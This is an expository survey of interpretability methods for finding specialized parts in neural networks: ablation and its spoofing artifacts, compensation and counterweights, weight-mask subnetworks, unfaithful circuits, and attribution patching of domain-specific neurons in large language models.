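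Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes them in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. If a researcher damages a network at random many times, some of the damage will happen to hurt one task more and some the other. Reporting only the two most extreme cases would make the network appear to have two modules. Random control groups guard against this, as does testing the chosen neurons on new data.

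A part can be necessary for only one task without being specialized for that task. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) reports the effects of removing single transistors from a simulated processor running video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped every game. Some transistors were necessary for just one game, but they implement simple operations, such as addition, that one game happens to need in a way that another does not.

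The cognitive scientist Chater concludes that double dissociation, as an abstract principle, cannot reliably reveal cognitive structure, so each case needs its own supporting evidence. For a neural network, that could mean checking what the neurons respond to and whether the effect recurs in networks trained from different random initial weights.

### Damage from unnatural activity

Removing neurons also puts the network into a state it may never have been in before. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model, so setting an activation to zero does not make it neutral. Common alternatives to zero are the neuron's average activation (mean ablation) and its activation on another input (resample ablation).

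In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It can delete information that later parts of the network need, or it can "spoof" by inserting false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals it never learned to handle. Only the harm from deletion measures what the removed part contributed.

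To reduce spoofing, they replace a part's activity with the constant a* that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on an input X, M(X, a) is its output with the part fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E is the average over inputs. Neither zero nor a* carries information about the particular input, so any extra damage from using zero must come from spoofing.

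That extra damage can be large. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant caused 11.1 percent as much damage as zero, 33.0 percent as much as the mean and 17.7 percent as much as resampling.

The least damaging replacement depends on the network. In GPT-2, replacing activations with their mean usually did less damage than replacing them with zero, but *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zero did significantly less damage in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. This may be because ReLU neurons often output zero anyway.

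Hod and colleagues' random groups partly control for spoofing, because they are removed in the same way as the clusters. But if a cluster's neurons are usually more active than those in the random groups, setting them to zero moves the network further from its normal state. The cluster could then look more important even if it carries no more information.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, confirmed that common interventions often push activity outside its natural range. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) separates harmless departures, which don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model does not normally use. This distinction is hard to test in a real network because nobody knows in advance which interventions worked through the model's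 normal pathways.

### Backup by other parts

Spoofing can make a part look more important than it is, and compensation can make it look less important. The adder made of two complete halves is the simplest case of compensation, since deleting either half does almost no damage.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters partly compensated for the removal of an earlier one. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers that normally lowered the preferred word's score also lowered it less. These effects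 were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

Dropout seemed a likely cause, but the developers had trained this model without it. McGrath and colleagues warn that a part may be important even if removing it does little damage.

The word "backup" suggests a spare part that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the signal for the answer, and varied that signal gradually instead of deleting it. For a later part r, they fitted the line

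E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

where E_r is how much r supports the correct answer and λ is the strength of the signal. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it favours neither answer, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. The constant own_r is what r contributes without the signal, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to it.

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. In the intact model, r contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it opposes the correct answer. With the signal neutralized, it contributes +1. It follows the same rule in both cases, though the change can look like a backup switching on. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight. The contribution of a spare part that switched on only after a failure would stay flat until the signal fell below some level, then rise.

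Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to it, and 52 of those were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit. They had selected parts with a visible connection to words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere in the models.

The distinction matters for modularity because a true backup duplicates a function, while a counterweight does not. Removing one part at a time causes only a small drop in performance in either case. Béna and Goodman warn that single-lesion experiments, including double dissociations, can mislead researchers about what causes what. Removing parts together can reveal a duplicate, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of parts. Sixteen groups form 120 pairs and more than 65,000 combinations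 in all.

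## Finding the weights that a subtask needs

Two computations can share a neuron, but researchers who remove groups of neurons assume that each neuron belongs to one part of the network. Csordás and colleagues instead search for the individual weights that a subtask needs. They give the example of an LSTM, a recurrent network in which neurons called gates control what stays in the network's memory. A gate can respond to the current input through one set of weights and to the memory through another. Clustering neurons would put the gate in one group and miss this division.

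### How mask training works

The method starts with a trained network and freezes its weights. Each weight gets a learnable number lᵢ, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−lᵢ))

The probabilities start at 0.9. At every training step, the method draws random weight masks, patterns of ones and zeros that keep weight i with probability pᵢ and otherwise set it to zero. It runs the masked network on examples of a single subtask and adjusts the l's to reduce

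loss on the subtask + α Σᵢ lᵢ

The second term pushes every probability down, so a weight's probability stays high only if the subtask needs that weight. By the end, most probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and the final mask keeps the weights with a probability above 0.5.

The masks are binary because values between zero and one could rescale the weights and so change what the network computes. But a slight change in lᵢ usually leaves a binary mask unchanged, so training has no useful gradient for adjusting lᵢ. The method therefore computes the output with the binary mask and the adjustments to lᵢ with a smooth approximation of the mask.

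If α is too low, the masks keep unnecessary weights, and two subtasks appear to share more weights than they do. If it is too high, the masks remove weights the subtask needs. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the whole task, raise α until accuracy starts to fall, and then lower it slightly.

To test whether a subtask has weights of its own, they invert its mask, keeping exactly the weights that the mask deleted. If the weights for addition serve only addition, the inverted network should fail to add but still be able to multiply. They also measure the overlap between the weight sets A and B of two subtasks in two ways:

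IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

IoMin = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights that both subtasks use, divided by the number that at least one uses. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) instead divides by the number of weights used by the subtask that uses fewer. If one subtask uses 100 weights and another uses the same 100 plus 300 more, the IoU is 0.25 and the IoMin is 1.

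### Specialization without reuse

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which operation to perform. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so the IoU would have been at most 0.26 even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights. The two masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers.

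With each mask applied, the networks performed that mask's operation perfectly but got at most 3 percent of answers right on the other. With the addition mask, the feedforward network (an MLP) added the numbers even when the extra input specified multiplication. The LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

Csordás and colleagues then trained networks on the double addition described earlier, with a + b and c + d as separate outputs. This task favors reusing one adder, because the operation is the same and the numbers come from the same range. The feedforward network received only one pair at a time, so the two additions never needed the same neurons at once. The table shows what happened when they inverted the masks, deleting all the weights that one function used.

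| Network | Function whose weights were deleted | Accuracy on that function | Accuracy on the other function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | 13% | 69% |
| Feedforward | Multiplication | 17% | 20% |
| LSTM | Addition | 2% | 6% |
| LSTM | Multiplication | 2% | 1% |
| Feedforward | First sum | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Second sum | 21% | 92% |
| LSTM | First sum | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Second sum | 2% | 99% |

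Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. The feedforward network could still multiply fairly well without the weights for addition, but it could hardly add without the larger set of weights for multiplication. The LSTM could not do either operation without the other's weights. The two identical sums, by contrast, were almost independent, so the networks had learned addition separately for each one.

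The method would have detected shared weights if the network had used them. Csordás and colleagues took a feedforward network trained on double addition and copied the first pair's input and output weights to the second pair, so that the two pairs were indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks for the two sums then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers.

In another check, the networks still scored around 90 percent on both sums after one sum's weights were deleted from only the hidden layers. The remaining hidden-layer weights must therefore be able to compute the "deleted" sum. A network can keep performing a function after losing the weights specific to it, which would also matter to anyone trying to remove a learned optimizer.

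#### Why networks relearn the same function

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because a network has to bring data from different places to the same module. In an ordinary network, the weights that move data also transform it. To reuse an adder, the network would have to learn to represent both pairs of numbers in the same form before they reach it, which seems harder than learning addition again.

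Csordás and colleagues found the same tendency when one network learned a series of MNIST tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. A new first layer could undo each shuffle, so all the other layers could be reused. They reset the first layer for every task, froze the other weights that earlier tasks used, and let training select from both the frozen and unused weights. But while there were enough free weights, less than 20 percent of a task's weights came from earlier tasks. Sharing increased when the free weights ran out, or when the masks were initialized to strongly favor old weights.

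If where the inputs and outputs are matters more than how similar the functions are, tasks with the same inputs and outputs should share more of the network. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, report results that fit this prediction. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or repeating its last symbol. They then learned masks over the activations of its neurons instead of its weights, replacing each deleted activation with its average. The subnetworks found for repeating the last symbol, repeating the whole string and swapping its two ends also performed well at copying, which is a large part of all three operations. Combining the masks of related operations produced subnetworks that could perform tasks other than those the original masks were learned for.

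Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, found even more sharing. Their network steered a simulated underwater vehicle towards a target species specified by extra inputs. Only about 1.5 percent of its weights distinguished one target from another, and about 85 percent of those led directly from the inputs that specified the target. The network may therefore use a single navigation system for every target, with a few weights that select between them, but two other factors could also explain some of the sharing. The full network had learned a mediocre policy that performed about equally on every target, and Csordás and colleagues warn that networks that have not learned their task well tend to share more weights. The pruning also removed only about a third of the weights, and masks that keep more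 weights overlap more.

### Weights for particular commands and classes

Reuse should help a network apply a known rule to a new case. Csordás and colleagues tested this with SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into sequences of actions. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only on its own. The subset still contained "twice" with other verbs, so a network with one general rule for "twice" should have kept it. Yet the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump". In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action.

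Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned patterns for particular combinations rather than reusable rules. A transformer trained on school mathematics similarly lost accuracy on hard problems when the mask came from easy problems of the same kind. But the SCAN result has another possible explanation. A network could have a general rule for "twice" and separate connections that pass "jump" to it. The mask would delete those connections because the subset never uses them, and the network would fail even though the rule was intact.

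They also looked for weights that serve a single class in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes and another on nine, keeping the missing class's connections to the output. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent, while accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop was close to 100 percent. Without the weights for airplanes, the small network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background.

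Hod and colleagues, by contrast, found few clusters of neurons that served a single class. They formed their clusters without using the classes, whereas the mask search specifically targeted weights that were unnecessary for the other nine classes. Mask training also favored deleting weights that raised the missing class's score, because that class was never the right answer. The drop in accuracy may therefore overestimate how many weights serve only one class.

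### Subnetworks for the parts of a rule

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick look for the weights behind intermediate steps in networks that learned only the combined task. Csordás and colleagues did not look for the weights behind such steps, for example a general "repeat" operation in SCAN. In one task from *Break It Down*, each example has four images, each showing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. The network could compute "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or it could learn a template for the combination.

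Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each half of the rule and tested the resulting subnetworks in two ways. First, the subnetwork for "inside" should do better when the odd image breaks the inside condition than when it breaks the contact condition. Second, when they delete that subnetwork from the full model, the remaining network should do better when the odd image breaks the contact condition. They tested two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, on three rules that combined inside, contact and the number of shapes. They left out a vision transformer because it failed to learn the tasks. They also tested BERT-Small, a small language model, on grammatical agreement. For example, the model had to learn that both the subject and the verb should be singular, and they used masks to look for a separate check of each word.

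In all 16 combinations of network, rule and condition analyzed, the subnetworks did significantly better on their own condition, but deleting them produced a significant difference between the conditions in only eight. ResNet50 separated "inside" and "number" well, but in the contact-and-number task, only contact had a separable part.

Pretraining made the language results more consistent. BERT-Small models that started from weights already trained on general text had more clearly separable subnetworks than models that started from random weights. Pretraining ResNet50 on unlabelled images of the shapes brought no clear benefit.

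### Can a mask create the subnetwork it finds?

Training a mask can produce abilities that the original network did not have. BERT-Small has about 12.8 million weights that a mask can keep or delete, which gives 2 to the power of 12.8 million possible masks. Some of the resulting subnetworks may perform the subtask by chance. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that a mask can make even a network with random weights classify images fairly well. Béna and Goodman, who use masks as one of their measures of specialization, note the same problem. Finding a subnetwork that performs addition is therefore not enough to show that the original network used those weights to add.

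Csordás and colleagues tested for this by masking only the layers near the input or only those near the output. If mask training had created a new way to do the task, the masked layers should no longer work with the untouched ones. Accuracy fell only slightly, except in the large feedforward network trained on double addition, which lost much more accuracy when they masked its early layers. The table's feedforward results for double addition come from this design, although a smaller version behaved normally. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the large network combined several parallel routes and that masking cut some of them halfway.

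The inverted masks provide better evidence. Nobody trained the inverted networks to do anything, so mask training cannot have taught them the second sum. The inverted feedforward network still gets 94 percent of those answers right, so it must have had this ability before mask training, and the ability must not depend on the deleted weights.

Lepori and colleagues addressed the objection by repeating their experiments on untrained networks. The masks again found subnetworks that did better on their own condition. For ResNet50, this advantage did not differ significantly from the one in trained networks in any of the six conditions, so finding a subnetwork was not evidence of learned structure. But deleting the subnetworks distinguished trained from untrained networks in three of the six image cases and all four language cases.

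This control has two weaknesses. An untrained network cannot do the task, so it has no ability that the deletion could selectively impair. Lepori and colleagues also tried up to 24 settings for each mask in the trained networks and chose the one with the clearest deletion result on validation data. They reused those settings for the untrained networks without a separate search, which could make the difference between trained and untrained networks look larger. A trained network known to have learned only the combined template would be a better comparison.

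As another control, *Sparse but Not Simpler* randomly shuffles the zeros and ones in its masks over a vision transformer's components, within each type of component. This shows that the choice of components matters. But a mask trained on a random network would pass the same test, since shuffling it would destroy whatever the training had found.

#### A circuit for a nonsense task

More recent work has also found misleading masks in trained language models. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with very few nonzero weights and used masks to extract small circuits, the connected parts that perform a narrow task. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and then trained masks on a nonsense task that the model should have no circuit for. The task was to continue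 a phrase with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Mask training found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

Drori also compared circuits with the original model on prompts outside the mask's training data. Each prompt named two people and ended just before a pronoun, "him" or "her", that should refer to the first. During mask training the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both people had the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many circuits gave it a probability near zero, so they were following a rule that the model did not use. Some nodes also responded to different things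 in the circuit than in the full model.

One cause may be the normalization step before the output, which rescales the model's activity to a standard size. If many nodes each contribute a little to the right answer, a mask can keep a few, which this step then amplifies. Holding the scale at its original values made the circuits much larger. It also made them generalize more like the original in one model, but worse in another.

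### Many masks for one task

Even a mask that reflects the original computation may be one of many. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs small enough to check every possible circuit. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found many circuits that perfectly computed whether exactly one of two inputs was on.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar result in GPT-2. They masked connections between attention heads and MLP layers, using the task in which the model has to work out that Mary gave the apple to John. One set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289 both solved every example, but they shared only 96, an IoU of 4.1 percent. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. The search for the second set penalized overlap with the first, but 20 searches without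 that penalty also produced different sets. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one of those sets, only 20 appeared in all of them.

Chen and colleagues argue that no connection is indispensable, but their evidence is mixed. No connection is common to all 20 sets they found, although random sets would almost never share one either. They also found a route of three connections that solved 86.7 percent of examples by itself. Deleting it from the sets reduced average accuracy to 52.3 percent, close to guessing, and new searches that excluded it found no small set that handled the whole task. When they searched separately for each of the task's two sentence patterns, however, they found sets that avoided the route, so the model can evidently handle either pattern without it.

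Low overlap between the masks of two subtasks is therefore weak evidence for separate parts, unless repeated masks for the same subtask overlap much more. Csordás and colleagues checked this in a small image classifier, where pairs of masks for the same task had an average IoU of 93 percent. Lepori and colleagues checked it in one ResNet50, where three masks for "inside" had an IoU of at least 96 percent in every layer, but three for "number" had an IoU of only 13 to 52 percent. The weights common to all three "inside" masks and those common to all three "number" masks had an IoU of 3 to 32 percent, which was lower in every layer than the IoU of the masks for either subtask.

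*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits in four models for the distinction between living and non-living things. When the researchers removed each circuit and repeated the search, they found no compact replacement that reproduced the models' behaviour. But this search ranked the remaining connections by their importance in the intact model, so it could have missed connections that become important only after the removal. Chen and colleagues looked for alternatives more thoroughly by training a new mask each time.

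#### Making masks harder to fool

The training objective affects how consistent the masks are. Csordás and colleagues train masks to produce right answers, while Mondorf and colleagues train them to match the full model's probabilities for every possible output. Chen and colleagues compared the two objectives on the GPT-2 task with an existing mask method. The lowest IoU between runs was 0.06 when masks were trained only for right answers and 0.34 when they were trained to match all the probabilities. Matching the probabilities excludes more of the alternative computations that happen to give the same answers.

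Networks with a known structure offer a more direct test. Mondorf and colleagues built networks for four of their string operations, using a program that converts code into transformer weights. Their masks recovered every neuron in the intended circuits. The method can therefore find a clean circuit where one exists, though a network built from code has a much cleaner structure than a trained one.

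The way a method deletes parts also affects which circuit it finds. According to *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), replacing activations with zero or their average can produce circuits that reflect how the model compensates for the deletion rather than how it normally works. Its method instead substitutes activations from a slightly altered prompt with a different right answer, so a circuit has to work despite misleading signals from the rest of the model.

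A commenter on Drori's post, who works on decomposing weights into components, proposes varying what gets deleted. A method that always deletes everything outside the circuit can produce a circuit that gives the right answer only because the effects of the deletions happen to cancel out. Deleting random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do the most damage, would expose such a circuit. The choice of subset would have to stay the same for a whole batch of inputs, because choosing the most damaging subset separately for each input could exploit random noise and break even a correct circuit.

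## How far different tasks use different neurons in language models

Training a weight mask takes a separate run for every task, and repeated runs can produce different masks. To compare dozens of tasks in models with billions of parameters, researchers need a score that takes less compute and can be calculated for all neurons at once.

### Attribution patching

The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is activation patching, a form of resample ablation that takes the replacement activation from a slightly different prompt. The researcher records how far the model's preference shifts from one answer to the other. Each neuron requires another run, and large language models have millions of neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two runs and one calculation of gradients:

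attributionᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

Here zᵢ is the activation of neuron i on each prompt. L is the model's score for the original prompt's right answer minus its score for the alternative prompt's right answer. The gradient ∂L/∂zᵢ is the rate at which L changes as the neuron's activation increases.

Han and colleagues illustrate the method with "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". L is then the score for "are" minus the score for "is". With invented numbers, three neurons might look like this:

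| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

Neuron A responds to the plural and pushes the model towards "are". Neuron B also responds to the plural but does not affect the verb. Neuron C strongly affects the verb but scores zero because its activation is the same for both prompts. The score therefore combines the upstream and downstream properties that Lange and colleagues measured separately.

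The formula assumes that the preference changes linearly with the activation, which is often wrong. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and measured effects for the connections in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, across three tasks, the estimates recovered known circuits better overall than a slower method based on activation patching. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking parts than for measuring each part's effect.

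### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to six language models, with between 24 and 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains. Each domain corresponds to a specialized network in the human brain. Eight language tasks covered grammar, word forms and word categories. Twenty tasks tested formal reasoning through arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine tested social reasoning about beliefs, emotions and norms.

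For each task, the researchers kept only prompt pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly. They scored every MLP neuron at the last position before the answer, summed its scores over all examples, and selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons, counting only those that supported the right answer. This gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. They compared tasks by Jaccard overlap, the same measure as the intersection over union used for weight masks.

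The average overlap was 12.9 percent for two tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for two tasks from different domains. In the largest model, where each task had 2,523 top neurons, two tasks shared roughly 560 of them if they came from the same domain and roughly 140 if they didn't. Two random sets of that size would share two or three. Most of a task's top neurons are therefore not shared with any one other task in its domain, though even tasks from different domains share more than they would by chance.

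Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by taking the top neurons of one task and running the model on another. They replaced those neurons' activations with the values they had on the second task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Lost by other domains when this domain's neurons change | Lost by this domain when other domains' neurons change |
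|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language is the most separate domain by either measure. Social reasoning is the least convincing case, since the difference between its within-domain losses and the cross-domain losses was not statistically significant in either direction. The headline averages are also weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs of source and target tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average within-domain loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

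A clustering algorithm given the overlaps but not the domain labels largely reproduced the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. This index is 1 when two groupings agree perfectly and averages 0 for random groupings. The researchers set the number of clusters to four, so the result is stronger evidence for the boundaries between the domains than for the number of domains.

The neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons also appeared in substantial numbers in early layers. The division therefore does not simply separate early layers from late ones, as the two-group cuts of small networks probably did.

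#### Misleading the model or depriving it

The loss of 25.9 points overstates how much the models need these neurons, because activations from the alternative prompt also spoof the model with evidence for the wrong answer. Han and colleagues also tried replacing the activations with their averages or with zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. These are the within-domain losses in percentage points:

| Domain | Alternative prompt | Average | Zero |
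|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Physical | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Same-domain losses were still larger than cross-domain losses, most of which were below one point. The pattern of specialization therefore holds under a different method, but the model usually answers correctly without those neurons.

A single example from the same model shows what a double dissociation could look like in free text. The researchers asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and silenced the top 5 percent of neurons for one domain at a time. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when its language neurons were silenced, and it wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions when its physical-reasoning neurons were silenced.

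### Are the domains just topics?

Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. As with the programming prompts of Yu and colleagues, the clusters could come from neurons that respond to the content shared by problems of the same type and play no part in reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. SBERT, a neural network that represents the meaning of whole sentences, gave the highest adjusted Rand index, 0.39. Averaged word vectors gave 0.36, word counts 0.12, and Qwen's own input vectors 0.04. All are well below the 0.78 from clustering by neuron overlap.

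They also predicted the overlap of each pair of tasks from how similar the prompts were and whether the tasks belonged to the same domain. When they controlled for any of the three simpler measures of similarity, same-domain pairs overlapped by about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations more than other pairs. When they used SBERT instead, the difference shrank to 0.14 but was still significant. Similarity in meaning, as measured by SBERT, therefore accounts for much of the domain effect, and a better measure might account for more.

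As a second control, the researchers ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It got both prompts of a pair right 77 percent of the time on language tasks but only 3 to 9 percent of the time on the three kinds of reasoning, where chance was 25 percent. It usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts. GPT-2's within-domain overlap was 2.7 times its cross-domain overlap, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

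This suggests that the finer divisions depend on being able to do the tasks, since GPT-2 can represent the topics. But attribution patching has little to measure when a model responds almost the same way to both prompts. GPT-2's top neurons for those tasks may therefore be mostly noise, which would not form clusters whatever the prompts were about. GPT-2 is also roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models. Following one model through training would be a cleaner comparison.

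### Overlap before any learning

In *Pre-carved Niches*, Li and Li (2026) did this for the earliest part of training. They trained a 410-million-parameter model from scratch twice and applied attribution patching at every step. Their 14 tasks followed those of Han and colleagues: eight on language, four on physical reasoning and two on social reasoning.

Two of the language tasks overlapped when the weights were still random. In both, the model must choose between a singular and a plural noun after a word such as "that" or "those". One task uses regular nouns ("boy" or "boys") and the other irregular ones ("axis" or "axes"). The two tasks shared 15.3 percent of their top neurons, about 3.6 times the baseline of 4.2 percent. The baseline was the average overlap, after one training step, between these tasks and a third in which an adjective comes before the noun.

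The overlap then stayed roughly level until it jumped twice, by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19 and by 15.4 points between steps 79 and 80. After the second jump, it stayed between 53 and 61 percent. The other run had similar jumps at slightly different steps. The size of the jumps did not follow the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, but Li and Li did not vary the learning rate to test its effect.

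These percentages are not comparable with those for the large models. Li and Li selected the top 1 percent of neurons for each task, or 983 neurons, and divided the number shared by two tasks by 983. A share s calculated this way corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of s/(2 − s), so 15.3 percent becomes about 8 percent. Their ratio of 3.6 also compares one closely related pair of tasks with two other pairs from the same family, rather than comparing pairs within a domain with pairs across domains.

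#### Where the early overlap comes from

A random network has learned nothing about nouns, so the early overlap must come from the prompts, the architecture or the scoring method. One likely source is where the researchers measured attribution. In both tasks, the prompt ends with "that" or "those", which is the word that differs between the paired prompts, so the same neurons in the first layer may react to the same change. About 40 percent of the top neurons for these two tasks were in the first layer. In the third task, both prompts in a pair end with the same adjective, and no first-layer neuron had any attribution.

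This explanation is incomplete, because when Li and Li inserted a random word between the determiner and the noun, the top neurons still included nearly as many from the first layer. They do not identify the mechanism.

Shared top neurons alone are not evidence that training produced shared mechanisms. Many of the 46 tasks in the larger study belong to families with nearly the same format. Eight of the arithmetic tasks cover four kinds of sum, written in digits or in words, and seven physical tasks use one template. Some of the 12.9 percent overlap within domains may reflect these formats. The best check would be to repeat the analysis on untrained copies of the large models.

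Han and colleagues suggest that specialization arises because separate neurons keep different computations from interfering with one another, both while the model processes a text and while it learns. Interference during learning cannot explain the early overlap, which exists before learning, but it could help explain how the pattern grows.

But much of the case for specialization still holds. The early overlap concerns one pair of tasks in one domain, not the division into four domains, and it more than tripled during training. The physical tasks, which the small model was not learning, overlapped with each other barely more than with tasks from other domains, except for a brief increase early on. This fits the GPT-2 result. An untrained network has no skill to lose, so the accuracy losses in the large models must depend on something they learned. The evidence so far also comes from only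 two runs of one small model, over fewer than 200 training steps.

#### Shared answers

Li and Li also found that changing the answer word in artificial prompts replaced about 85 percent of a task's top neurons. This points to a gap in Han and colleagues' controls for meaning, which covered the similarity of the prompts but not of the answers. Most of their arithmetic tasks and several of their code tasks have numbers as answers, so neurons that raise the scores of number words could rank highly in all of them without calculating anything. The logic tasks would help to test this because their answers are words or formulas. If they overlap with arithmetic about as much as the code tasks do, shared answers cannot be the main reason for the overlap between arithmetic and code.

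### Looking for the brain's networks

Neuroscientists often find specialized brain regions with a localizer, an experiment that compares activity in two conditions. For example, regions that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of non-words belong to the language network. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used this method on language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They gave the models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the 1 percent of units whose activity was higher for sentences by the largest margin. Each unit was a single number in the output of a transformer block, rather than a neuron inside an MLP.

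Setting these units to zero severely damaged performance on language tests in all ten models tested. Given the prompt "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B produced a string of fragments such as "foolfool", but it finished the sentence normally when the same number of random units were zeroed instead. Zeroing just 0.125 percent of the units clearly lowered performance.

To find units for demanding reasoning, the researchers compared hard and easy arithmetic. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the units had the expected selective effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

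A larger follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, and its results were more negative. Removing the most responsive units did not lower performance on the matching tasks significantly more than removing random units did. On a mathematics test, removing the least responsive units caused the largest drop. Removing units found with arithmetic lowered scores on all three theory-of-mind tests more than removing units found with the belief stories did.

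These failures may be due more to the localizers than to the models. A localizer selects units by how they respond, without testing whether the response affects the answer, so it would select neuron B in the earlier example along with neuron A. The belief localizer also used only ten stories per condition.

The striking language result has a similar weakness. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that language models contain a few outlier neurons whose values are up to 20 times larger than those of other neurons in the same layer. A search for large differences in activity is likely to pick these outliers, and setting them to zero can wreck a model whatever they do. Comparison with randomly chosen neurons doesn't rule out this explanation, because a random group would contain few of the outliers.

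#### Is language separate from thought?

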